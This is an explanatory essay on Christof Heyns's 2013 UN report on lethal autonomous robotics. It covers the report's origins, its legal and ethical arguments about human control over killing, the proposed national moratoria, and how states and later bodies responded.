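# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN report on lethal autonomous robotics

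## What was the report, and how did it come about?

Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) is a 22-page United Nations document, numbered A/HRC/23/47, about weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. Heyns called them lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs. The press preferred "killer robots", and most later writers say "autonomous weapons". Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013. He acknowledged in paragraph 45 that no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy.

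### Heyns and his office

Heyns, who died in March 2021 at the age of 62, was a South African human rights lawyer. He helped found the Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria during the apartheid-era states of emergency, and later ran the centre and then the law faculty. According to Bradlow and Viljoen's *Christof Heyns (1959–2021)* (2021), he served as Special Rapporteur from 2010 to 2016 and sat on the UN Human Rights Committee from 2017 to 2020. He was not a robotics specialist. He had written his doctorate on civil disobedience, and Thomas Probert, a colleague at Pretoria, recalled in an obituary that much of his UN work dealt with protests and police use of force.

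The UN Commission on Human Rights created the office in 1982. It was the Commission's first special rapporteurship on a theme, as Alston noted in his 2007 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Holders are independent and unpaid, according to FIDH's *The Special Procedures of the Human Rights Council*. They do not represent their own countries and may serve for at most six years, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Special procedures*.

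A Special Rapporteur can question governments about particular killings, visit countries that agree to a visit, and publish findings and recommendations, but nobody has to follow the recommendations. At the session where Heyns presented his report on robots, he also presented one on India that had recommended a body of inquiry into extrajudicial killings. India rejected the idea as impractical and unnecessary, according to UN Geneva (2013). Philip Alston, who held the office before Heyns, recorded in *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010) that the United States had chosen not to respond to the substance of his June 2010 report on targeted killings, and that Israel and Russia had ignored it.

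The Human Rights Council, which replaced the Commission, is a body of 47 states. The UN General Assembly created it in 2006 to address human rights violations and make recommendations about them, according to UNHCR's *UN Human Rights Council*. Its recommendations do not bind states, so governments could choose whether to do what Heyns asked for in 2013.

### From drones to robots

Heyns, an expert on unlawful killing, took up weapons that did not yet exist partly for legal reasons. His office is concerned with the right to life, which two bodies of law protect. Human rights law protects individuals from the state in peace and in war, and outside armed conflict it permits lethal force only under strict conditions. International humanitarian law governs how armed conflict is fought. It allows a soldier to shoot an enemy combatant on sight, which a police officer may not do to a suspect, but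 it also sets limits.

Two of those limits matter most for robots. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and forbids them to target civilians. Proportionality requires them to weigh, before an attack, the harm they expect to civilians against the military advantage they anticipate. A commander might lawfully bomb an arms depot knowing that a passer-by could die, but might act unlawfully by bombing a single parked truck at the same risk. A killing that breaches the right to life is an arbitrary deprivation of life. Heyns stressed in paragraph 36 that this is unlawful in both peacetime and armed conflict, so his mandate covered both.

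The report also grew out of concerns about drones. On 3 November 2002 a missile, allegedly fired from an American Predator drone, killed six men travelling in a car in Yemen. Asma Jahangir, then the Special Rapporteur, asked the US government to explain how the strike was consistent with international law. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter in a compendium of Alston's and Heyns's reports, describes the long correspondence that followed between Alston and the United States. Alston concluded in 2010 that a drone is no different in law from a gun or a helicopter that fires missiles, but that outside armed conflict a targeted killing by drone is almost never likely to be legal.

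In his final report to the General Assembly, in August 2010, Alston turned to machines that need less human control and gave them about half the pages. He complained that human rights organisations had a "catch-up mentality" and treated robotics as an exotic topic that could wait until the weapons were in use. He thought there were several reasons for this. Most of the information stayed inside military research establishments and specialist journals, and few human rights experts could follow the technology anyway. The public saw the attractions of robots more readily than the drawbacks. Rich countries were building machines whose harmful effects would fall mainly on poorer ones.

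Alston wanted to act early because he saw no inherent reason why designers could not build legal safeguards into the machines from the start. He asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian representatives, lawyers, philosophers, scientists and developers. The group would consider safety standards at least as good as those for a comparable manned system, testing before deployment, and recording equipment that would let investigators examine a wrongful killing. The agenda was fairly hopeful, and much of it assumed that the weapons would arrive. Alston left the question of whether lethal force should ever be fully automated to his closing paragraph.

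Heyns had only just taken office when he put this request to the General Assembly's human rights committee in October 2010. The words that Reuters' *UN urged to set up panel on ethics of robot weapons* (2010) attributes to him are largely Alston's. Two and a half years later, in paragraph 35 of his own report, Heyns wrote that he was repeating and strengthening the proposal, and he added a call for national moratoria.

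He also made a fuller argument about timing. Governments able to build LARs had indicated that they had no current plans to use them. Heyns gave this limited weight, because aeroplanes and drones had also first been used in war only for surveillance, and states had dropped their early objections to arming them once they saw an advantage (paragraph 29). He set out a dilemma in paragraph 33, citing David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People know too little about a technology's risks to frame a good response before it exists, but once it exists, vested interests may prevent control. He also thought that people's expectations of LARs in 2013 would influence investment in them, so forecasts could be partly self-fulfilling. The dilemma is a better argument for pausing than for any particular rule, since it implies that nobody in 2013 knew enough to write one. Heyns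 seems to have seen this, and described his report as "a call for pause".

### Who Heyns consulted

Heyns began by meeting roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and other international lawyers at his own institute in Pretoria in 2012 because, he said later, "I needed to get up to speed on how these robots work" (University of Pretoria, 2014). New York University School of Law prepared background papers and hosted an expert consultation in October 2012, and the European University Institute in Florence hosted another in February 2013. Heyns thanked Sarah Knuckey for the New York work; she had also helped to research Alston's 2010 report. In 2014 Heyns said he had learned most from the military people, which surprised him given his human rights background.

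Members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that launched in April 2013 to seek a treaty ban, also gave Heyns input on several occasions while he was drafting the report, according to Mary Wareham's *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). Wareham coordinated the Campaign, so she had no reason to play down its role. Heyns, however, asked for a moratorium and left open the question of the permanent ban that the Campaign wanted.

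In paragraph 31, Heyns described the two sides of a debate that was already under way. Human Rights Watch had called for a blanket ban in *Losing Humanity* (November 2012). Critics of this kind held that robots could never meet the requirements of the law and, even if they could, should not decide who lives and dies. On the other side, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had argued that autonomous weapons, within proper limits, could make war more humane and save lives. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", a component meant to keep a military robot within the law.

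### What counts as a LAR

Heyns used an existing definition of LARs. In paragraph 38 he described them as robotic weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by a human operator. Both the US Department of Defense, a likely builder of the weapons, and Human Rights Watch, one of their main opponents, had endorsed this wording.

The definition rests on a simple picture of a robot. Sensors take in the surroundings, processors "decide" how to respond, and effectors, such as a gun, carry the decision out. How much the processors do alone is a matter of degree. Military writers describe the degrees by asking where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of decisions that ends in an attack:

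- **In the loop:** a person takes the decision to use force. Armed drones work this way. Nobody sits in the aircraft, but an operator on the ground chooses the target and decides when to fire.
- **On the loop:** the machine selects and attacks, while a supervisor monitors it and can override its decisions.
- **Out of the loop:** the machine selects and attacks with no human part in the individual decision. People still give it its goals, switch it on and, if necessary, switch it off, which Heyns called the "wider loop" in paragraph 40.

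In paragraph 41, however, Heyns argued that a supervisor's veto may have little effect, because a robot often makes decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. If a machine detects a target and fires before its operator can read the screen, Heyns would count the operator as out of the loop and the machine as a LAR, even if the operator has a stop button. His test is therefore whether a person has enough time and information to intervene.

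Alston had raised a similar worry in 2010, citing research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once. This research concerned people flying aircraft remotely, so it supports the point about vetoes only indirectly, but it suggests that human attention is easily overstretched.

Heyns also distinguished "autonomous" from "automatic" systems. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting. An autonomous system can operate in an open and changing one, so its actions may be unpredictable, especially in the chaos of a battle or when it meets other autonomous systems. He added in paragraph 43 that autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with free will or moral agency, and that sentient robots were "not currently in the picture".

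### What existed in 2013

Paragraph 45 of the report lists weapons and prototypes with some degree of autonomy. The American Phalanx system for cruisers automatically detected, tracked and engaged incoming threats such as anti-ship missiles. Israel's Harpy was a "fire-and-forget" weapon that searched for radar emitters and destroyed them. In the demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, guard robots made by Samsung Techwin detected people with infrared sensors. Humans operated the robots, but they also had an "automatic mode". Alston had described the Korean robot as having a machine gun and software for recognising possible intruders. Operators in a remote command centre decided whether to fire, though according to media accounts the robot could also fire on its own.

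These examples show how hard the line is to draw. Read literally, the definition of a LAR seems to cover Phalanx, which selects and engages targets by itself. Phalanx could also be classed as merely automatic, because missiles flying at a ship make for a fairly predictable setting, but Heyns did not sort the systems he listed into the categories he had just defined. Harpy is even harder to classify. In 2010 Alston had placed it among weapons with a human in the loop, alongside the Predator drone, while Heyns called it autonomous in 2013. The United States used this ambiguity when the Council discussed the report. According to UN Geneva, its delegation said the issue was not new, because certain missiles that could operate in an autonomous mode had been in service for decades.

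Heyns was not entirely consistent about how near the weapons were. In paragraph 44 he wrote that it was almost impossible to determine how close fully autonomous robots were to being ready for use. But he told reporters "We are pretty close", in Associated Press' *UN expert urges moratorium on 'killer robots'* (2013), and spoke of machines gaining the power to kill at "the turn of a switch". The Korean robot makes that phrase reasonable for a sentry gun on a closed border, but it is much less clear that anyone in 2013 was close to a machine that could apply distinction and proportionality in a crowded city.

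### Publication, and the question of the right forum

The report is dated 9 April 2013. The UN posted it on the Council's website on 26 April, a few days after the Campaign's launch in London, and Heyns presented it on 30 May. Wareham called it the first in-depth review of the issue under UN auspices, which somewhat discounts the eleven pages Alston had already written. The discussion that followed Heyns's presentation has a stronger claim to be a first. Article 36, a disarmament organisation that belonged to the Campaign, reported in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that states had never before debated fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

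Some delegations thought the Council was the wrong place to discuss lethal autonomous robotics. The European Union preferred the UN's arms control bodies, and the United States said the issues went beyond the Council's core expertise. Brazil and France suggested the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons, through separate protocols. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

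Heyns wanted both arms control and human rights bodies involved. Arms control talks deal mainly with war, and he feared that governments would also use LARs at home, against demonstrators or political opponents, where only human rights law applies. He was still making this argument in 2016, when he warned the General Assembly of a "protection gap" if the Council ignored the use of such weapons in domestic law enforcement, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

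In the report, Heyns argued that LARs might be unable to comply with either body of law, might leave nobody responsible for a killing, and perhaps should never have the power to decide whether people live or die. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on them while an international panel of experts worked out what to do.

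## Why did Heyns argue that machines should not decide to kill?

Some of Heyns's reasons depend more than others on the state of the technology. He doubted that robots could obey the law of war, but that objection would weaken if the robots improved. He also feared that LARs would make wars more frequent and leave nobody accountable for unlawful deaths, problems that better engineering would only partly solve. His objection in principle, that a machine should not decide who dies, would apply no matter how well the machine performed.

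### Obeying the law of war

Heyns wrote in paragraph 63 that if LARs could not comply with international humanitarian law, they should be prohibited. He did not require them to be perfect. Supporters of LARs wanted to compare them with the people who would otherwise make the decisions, and he remarked that this is not always a very high standard.

Distinction is hard to program because a programmer has to turn legal categories into something a sensor can detect. A wounded or surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target but may look much like one who is still fighting. In a counter-insurgency, fighters may not wear uniforms, so an attacker can often recognise them only by interpreting their behaviour. Heyns later gave the example of a hunter carrying a gun, who could be mistaken for a fighter.

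Proportionality may be even harder for a machine to judge. The value of a target changes during a war. A bridge matters a great deal when enemy tanks are about to cross it, but perhaps very little later that day. Military lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander", and Heyns thought it remained to be seen whether anyone could put these into code (paragraph 72).

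Ronald Arkin's engineering answer was the "ethical governor", which checks each attack the robot decides on before the weapon can fire. It blocks any attack that breaks rules taken from the law and from the robot's orders. But a rule against shooting civilians helps only if the robot has already recognised the civilian. The governor relies on the sensors and software that supply its information for that recognition, which is the hardest part of distinction.

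Heyns still took the case for robots seriously. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to save his own life. A robot can move closer and hold its fire until the stranger shoots, because at worst a machine is lost. Robots also would not typically act out of revenge or panic (paragraph 54).

Heyns concluded in paragraph 74 that whether LARs could comply with the law would depend on the situation. A system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply. A system that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. This is a big concession, because it supports limits on where and how armies use LARs better than it supports a general prohibition. Heyns asked whether states could distinguish situations where LARs would be permitted from those where they would be prohibited. Some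 experts had suggested that commanders should at first keep the proportionality decision and leave other tasks to the machine.

He conceded more in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), where he accepted that machines would comply in more and more cases as the technology advanced. But he thought some of the easy cases proved little. If a commander sends a robot into an area without civilians, the commander has made the distinction between civilians and combatants by choosing the place. Heyns also wanted autonomous weapons to face closer scrutiny than the average soldier, partly because soldiers are usually judged by other soldiers, who tend to be lenient.

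### More wars, and more force at home

A robot that obeyed the law in every attack might still lead to more attacks. Heyns argued in paragraphs 57 and 58 that people hold back from war partly because they do not want to die, lose relatives or kill. If a state can fight without risking its soldiers, its public may lose interest and leave the decision about going to war to officials, who will treat it as a matter of money and diplomacy.

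LARs could then reduce the deaths in each war but increase deaths overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that without LARs there are 10 wars that kill 1,000 people each, or 10,000 in total. With LARs, each war kills only 500 people, but governments start 25 wars, and 12,500 people die. If deaths per war fall by half, the total rises when the number of wars more than doubles. Heyns did not estimate whether the number of wars would rise that much, so he identified a risk without showing that it is likely.

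Critics replied that this reasoning would also count against smart bombs and high-altitude bombing, which protect the side that uses them too. Few people think that armies should give up accurate weapons to keep war frightening. Heyns answered in paragraph 60 that reducing the risk to soldiers is different from removing it, because a conflict in which one side faces no danger may be closer to one-sided killing than to war. This argument is about fairness and does not help estimate how many people would die. It also applies to drones, as Heyns partly admitted when he wrote that LARs take the existing problems to their extreme.

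Heyns's better reply is that governments may be making the wrong comparison when they present unmanned weapons as a cheaper alternative to sending troops. If the public would never have supported an invasion, the real alternative may have been to use no force at all. He added in paragraph 87 that an enemy with no soldiers to shoot at might attack the civilians of the state that sent the robots.

Governments might also use LARs outside war. States had already used drones to kill suspected terrorists far from any battlefield, and Heyns expected LARs to make this worse. On domestic use, he repeated another writer's observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups (paragraph 84). Such robots would appeal to a ruler whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

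The law restricts lethal force much more tightly for a police robot than for a military one. Heyns set out the rules in a 2014 talk to the CCW, reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Police may kill intentionally only when strictly necessary against an imminent threat to life, which normally means a threat seconds away. They may not shoot a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if he will escape. A robot would therefore have to judge what a person intends to do in the next few seconds. Self-defence, which police officers often rely on, would not apply to a robot because it has no life of its own to protect.

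Heyns returned to policing in his 2014 report to the General Assembly (A/69/265). By then companies were selling unmanned systems for police work. The South African firm Desert Wolf was producing a crowd-control drone called the Skunk, and a German firm had developed a system that released tear gas automatically if an intruder ignored a warning. Heyns now thought the word "lethal" had narrowed the discussion too much, since a robot that fires rubber bullets raises many of the same problems. He asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene experts on the legality of such weapons.

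### Who would answer for the death?

Suppose a LAR mistakes the man with the piece of metal for a fighter and kills him, though nobody intended it. In paragraphs 75 to 81, Heyns asked who would be responsible for such a death. The robot could not be, because it has no moral agency, and imprisoning it would achieve nothing.

The programmer may have written one part of the software years earlier, with a different war in mind. A vast number of people help to build a LAR, and Heyns thought it unlikely that any one of them would understand how all the parts interact. The manufacturer might be easier to hold responsible, because strict product liability can make a company pay for a defective product without proof that it was careless. But courts had hardly tested such laws on robots. The dead man's family would have to sue in a foreign country, often without the money to do so, and if they won,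 they would receive damages but no one would be convicted.

Armies would normally consider first whether the commander is responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is responsible for a subordinate's crime if he "knew or should have known" that the subordinate planned it and did nothing to prevent it, or if he failed to punish it afterwards. The doctrine fits robots badly because a robot does not plan crimes and nobody can punish it. The commander could normally have foreseen the robot's mistake only if he understood its programming, and Heyns was unsure whether commanders would understand it well enough to justify convicting them. The case would be different if the commander had read a report that the same model had shot two farmers the week before.

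Heyns named the subordinate who switched the robot on and the political leader who approved the weapon as people who might be held responsible, but he did not examine either closely. The subordinate probably knew no more than the commander, and the political leader was even further removed from the killing. The remaining candidate is the state, which is responsible under international law for what its forces do and can pay compensation. Heyns thought the law might need to put more emphasis on state responsibility, although a state's payment does little to deter any particular officer.

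Heyns concluded in paragraph 80 that if nobody can appropriately or practically be held responsible for what LARs do, all use of them will go unpunished. He considered a weapon unethical and unlawful if its nature makes responsibility impossible. He cited "Killer Robots", a 2007 article in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. According to Sparrow, as a machine becomes more autonomous, it becomes less fair to blame its programmer or commander for what it does, and blaming the machine is pointless.

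However, Heyns weakened this conclusion in his next paragraph, where he listed ways to close the gap. States could assign responsibility before they use a LAR, or split it among several people. They could also require recording equipment and a review of the footage after every killing, or amend the rules on command responsibility. If any of this works, the gap is a fault in the present law, which states can change, and the weapon is not unlawful by nature.

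Some of the remedies are better than others. Recordings would show what the man did with the metal and whether an operator had ignored a warning, and they might give investigators more evidence than a soldier's memory usually does. Assigning responsibility in advance is fair only if the person named has the power to refuse to use the weapon; otherwise the army has merely chosen a scapegoat. On splitting responsibility, Heyns himself warned in 2017 that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is".

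Other writers denied that there was much of a gap. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling it at the moment it happens, for instance by deploying a weapon that he knows cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016 that responsibility is secondary to whether the weapon distributes risk fairly.

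There can also be a gap in legal responsibility when humans decide to kill, because a soldier who reasonably mistakes a civilian for a fighter has committed no crime. Heyns accepted this in his 2016 report to the General Assembly, reprinted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, though he thought that a soldier keeps a moral responsibility to avoid repeating the error, and that this responsibility would disappear if computers chose the targets. The legal gap that LARs would add is therefore narrower than paragraph 80 of the 2013 report implies. It covers killings that would have been crimes if a person had decided on them, but that nobody involved could have foreseen.

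Heyns later replied that accountability is part of the right to life, so a state violates that right again when nobody can answer for an unlawful killing. A speaker quoted by the Global Campus of Human Rights used rough figures to illustrate the problem, asking what should happen about computers' mistakes if people are wrong 40 per cent of the time and computers 10 per cent. The question is fair, but on those figures computers would also make 30 fewer mistakes in every hundred decisions. In paragraph 75 of the 2013 report, Heyns had valued accountability because it protects civilians by deterring violations. On that reasoning, a machine that protected civilians better without accountability would have a good deal in its favour.

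### The objection in principle

In paragraph 92 Heyns widened the concern from mainly civilians to everyone a LAR might kill, including enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. He asked whether it might still be "inherently wrong" to let LARs decide whom to kill, even if they could comply with the law and would save lives overall.

Heyns took the legal version of the argument from the philosopher Peter Asaro. Asaro argued that the law of war implicitly requires a human to decide to use lethal force, and that nobody may delegate that decision to an automated process. On this view, a killing that no human decided on is inherently arbitrary, and the law forbids arbitrary killing, even if the target was lawful and the machine made no mistake. Heyns supported this with the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires combatants to be commanded by a person, and with the Martens Clause, a long-standing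 rule that appeals to "the principle of humanity" where no specific rule applies.

This argument does not show that the people who wrote these rules meant to forbid decisions by machines, because they had no reason to consider anything except human decisions. The Hague rule also concerns combatants, and the two sides disagree about whether a LAR is more like a combatant or a weapon.

Heyns also made a moral argument. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he wrote in paragraph 94, and so should not have power over human life and death. He thought that a person should have to make the decision and live with the consequences. In paragraph 97, he also worried about replacing soldiers with machines that meet the legal minimum and never do better. His 2017 article gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. A robot set to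 use all the force that the law permits would have fired on it. Stigler could have shot it down and earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety.

Heyns posed all this as a question, and wrote that if the answer went against LARs, "no other consideration" could justify them. But his sentence about morality and mortality already answers the question, so the 2013 report sounds less tentative than its form suggests.

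An obvious objection is that people in a war zone are owed fewer deaths, and that it matters little to them whether a human or a machine does the killing. A family whose house a more accurate weapon would have spared could reasonably ask what it gained from having a human make the mistake. Heyns made part of this argument himself in paragraph 65, where he noted that if LARs could comply with the law better than soldiers, states might have a duty to use them, just as some human rights groups had argued that armies with smart bombs should use them in place of less accurate ones.

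### How Heyns's view developed

Heyns considered this conflict between saving lives and respecting dignity for several years. In his 2014 talk to the CCW, he said he could see no quick and easy answer and that neither right should automatically prevail. A year later, he told the same forum that his first inclination, as the UN's expert on the right to life, had been to support anything that saved lives. He had since concluded that the lives fully autonomous weapons might save were "a benefit we have to do without", and he now favoured a ban on such weapons.

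Heyns changed his mind partly because of the idea of meaningful human control, a standard for how far a person must govern each use of force. The standard has never had one agreed definition, but it gave him a way to separate acceptable machines from unacceptable ones. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he illustrated it with a hostage rescue. Several snipers each choose a target, and a computer fires all the rifles together once every sniper has a clear shot. Heyns thought this use legitimate because people have chosen whom to shoot. He said that autonomous weapons were acceptable only as "good tools", meaning that people must use them for their own purposes and the weapons must aim at least as well as people do.

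The hard cases fall between the snipers and a robot that searches for targets on its own. Heyns raised one in 2015, when he considered a weapon released into an area without civilians. The operator may have made the real decision by choosing the area, but Heyns thought it would also matter how long the weapon waited before it fired, though he did not specify a limit.

Heyns gave his fullest account of dignity in his 2017 article. He argued that people have dignity because each is irreplaceable and deserves individual consideration. With an autonomous weapon, a programmer decides in advance, from imagined situations, what sort of person it will kill. Heyns compared this with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature fixes the sentence before any judge has seen the accused. The target also loses the hope, however faint, that the enemy will show mercy.

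The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a soldier under fire, unlike a judge, may have almost no time to consider the person he might kill. Artillery crews also kill people they never see. Heyns allowed for this by accepting that a person need not consider every shot, as long as someone deliberates at some point before the attack. But that makes a LAR less different from an ordinary long-range weapon than his phrase "death by algorithm" suggests.

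Sharkey (2018) compared several meanings of dignity and reached a similar view. Autonomous weapons may offend against dignity, she argued, but so do other weapons, and campaigners would be unwise to rely on this argument alone. Human Rights Watch still made the argument in an April 2025 report on autonomous weapons and human rights. According to Common Dreams, the report held that the concerns about dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors. Evidence about accuracy therefore could not settle the disagreement.

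Heyns's ideas also reached the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2018 the Committee adopted General Comment 36, its guidance on the right to life under article 6 of the Covenant. In paragraph 65, the Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. It said that no state should develop and use them, in war or in peace, until it is clear that their use would respect the right to life and other applicable international law.

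Heyns was a member of the Committee at the time, but Yuval Shany, the rapporteur, led the discussion of the draft, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018). The clearest sign of Heyns's influence is a footnote to paragraph 65, which cites his 2013 recommendations for moratoria and an expert panel. The paragraph also resembles his view that those who want to use LARs should have to prove their case (paragraph 109 of his report). But it does not adopt Asaro's argument. It would allow a weapon that met the legal tests, and under the preceding paragraph, lethal force consistent with the law of war is, in general, not arbitrary.

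The Committee went further on policing when it drafted its next general comment, on peaceful assembly, with Heyns as rapporteur. In November 2019 the members agreed that the text must prohibit the use of autonomous weapons, lethal or less lethal, during an assembly, even though such weapons were not yet available, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes the First Reading of Its Draft General Comment* (2019).

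## What did the moratorium ask of states, and did they comply?

Heyns's main request, in paragraph 113, was for the Human Rights Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium on LARs. Each moratorium would cover "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of these weapons, and would last until states had agreed on an international framework for them. In paragraph 118 he made the same request directly to states, though he cited the wrong paragraph for the list of activities.

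### What the list left out

Heyns deliberately left research and development off the list, since he named them in paragraph 103 among the activities that weapons treaties typically restrict. His likely reason appears in paragraph 49, where he called the free pursuit of science a powerful disincentive to regulating research. Under his moratorium, a university team could have kept writing software that recognises armed men, and a company could have designed a gun turret to go with it, but nobody could have tested the two together as a weapon.

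The UN's press release described the moratorium inconsistently. Wittes (2013), in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, reprinted the release, in which Heyns called for "a global pause in the development and deployment" of LARs. This was wider than the report's request, but the release then gave a narrower list of activities, omitting the report's words "at least" and "testing". Article 36 also summarised the request as a moratorium on development. A government deciding whether to comply would have needed to know whether Heyns meant to include development, since years of design work come before there is anything to produce or deploy.

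Read strictly, the moratorium's ban on testing would also have stopped supporters of LARs from gathering the evidence that Heyns himself demanded of them. In paragraph 109 he wrote that those who wanted to deploy LARs would have to show, with considerable proof, that particular uses should be permitted. But a manufacturer can hardly prove that its robot recognises a surrendering soldier without testing the robot.

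Heyns asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a panel of experts in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel would take stock of the technology, assess the existing law, propose a framework and publish a report within a year (paragraph 114). The moratoria had no end date. A state that wanted LARs would have had a reason to negotiate, but a state that opposed them could have prolonged the moratoria by refusing to agree to any framework.

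In paragraph 120, Heyns also made a more modest request, that states at least explain their procedures for reviewing new weapons and be as open as possible about how they test robots. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. States carry out these reviews themselves and need not publish the results.

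### Pause, ban or existing law

Heyns chose a pause largely because of Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that people know too little to control a technology before it exists and face too many vested interests to control it afterwards. A moratorium addresses both problems by giving the panel time to learn before companies build production lines and armies come to depend on the weapons.

The nature of robots gave Heyns another reason for a pause. The same platform can carry bomb-disposal tools or a gun, and robots gain autonomy in small steps (paragraph 48). A treaty banning particular components would therefore also cover many harmless machines. In paragraph 101, Heyns reported strong arguments for regulating the intended use of the technology instead. Rules on intended use would take longer to work out than a list of banned components, which favours a pause, but focusing on use also makes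 the pause hard to define.

Supporters of an immediate ban shared his worry about vested interests. In *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic appealed to the precautionary principle. As applied to the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, the principle means that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The two groups argued that governments should act at once because nobody had proved whether better technology would solve the problems of autonomous weapons.

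This argument supports a pause about as well as a ban, since either would keep the weapons out of use while the uncertainty lasted. If trials later showed that some of the weapons saved civilians, states could end a pause more easily than undo a treaty ban.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC had a better argument about enforcement. If states restricted the weapons to certain places, investigators would have to decide after each attack whether, for example, a group of farmhouses counted as a populated area. Under a ban, any use would be a violation. Defenders of cluster munitions had argued that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but armies went on to use them widely in populated areas. This is a serious objection to Heyns's suggestion that states might distinguish acceptable uses of LARs from unacceptable ones, but not to his moratorium, which Human Rights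 Watch and IHRC welcomed as a possible first step.

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whose defence of autonomous weapons Heyns had cited, replied to him in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They thought he had presented the other side better than most supporters of a ban did, and they agreed that the weapons needed regulation. But they argued that the law of war already had robust standards, which states could develop through national rules and shared practices. They expected the states building the technology to take those standards more seriously than anything from the UN's human rights office.

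They also thought a moratorium would share many of a ban's faults. It would be hard in practice to tell autonomous weapons from highly automated ones. The states most willing to join would be those with the least invested in the weapons, and the most worrying actors would cheat.

The objection about definition is strong. According to the transcript in Wareham's report, the existing weapons that the American delegate mentioned at the Council included the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences. Paragraph 113 makes no exception for such defences. Read literally, it would have required the United States to stop using their autonomous mode, which Heyns can hardly have intended.

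Relying on existing law has its own weakness because, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC pointed out, the law of war mainly governs how armies use weapons and does much less to stop anyone from developing or producing them. Shared practices would also depend on governments being candid about secret programmes.

### Was there already an American moratorium?

On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described as the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons. In paragraph 108, Heyns commended the directive as "a form of moratorium" and hoped it would help win support for moratoria elsewhere.

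The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as the directive is called, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It allowed some weapons to go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which must not choose new targets for themselves if they lose contact with their operators;
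- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a manned base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

Anything else needed the approval of two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before the armed forces received it. These officials had to check, among other things, that the weapon had undergone realistic testing and a legal review. For an urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive everything except the legal review. A drone that hunted enemy soldiers on its own was therefore not prohibited, but a contractor who proposed one would have faced a demanding procedure.

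People have described this procedure in very different ways. Human Rights Watch (2013) said the directive was in effect "the world's first moratorium" on lethal fully autonomous weapons and required a human "in-the-loop" for up to ten years. CSIS, a Washington research institute, disputed such readings in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, saying that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop, a phrase that never appears in the department's policy. The American delegate in Geneva thanked Heyns for recognising the directive, but called it a "prudent, flexible, and responsible framework" for developing and using autonomy.

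The directive's text supports the American description. A moratorium suspends an activity until some condition changes, but the directive let officials authorise the activity whenever a proposal satisfied them. Heyns's reasoning would make any licensing requirement a moratorium. The ten years came from a clause under which the directive would lapse in November 2022 unless the department renewed it, not from a promise to wait that long. The directive also set out how officials should approve sales of autonomous weapons abroad, although transfer was among the activities Heyns wanted suspended. It did resemble his proposals in requiring whoever wanted a weapon to make the case for it.

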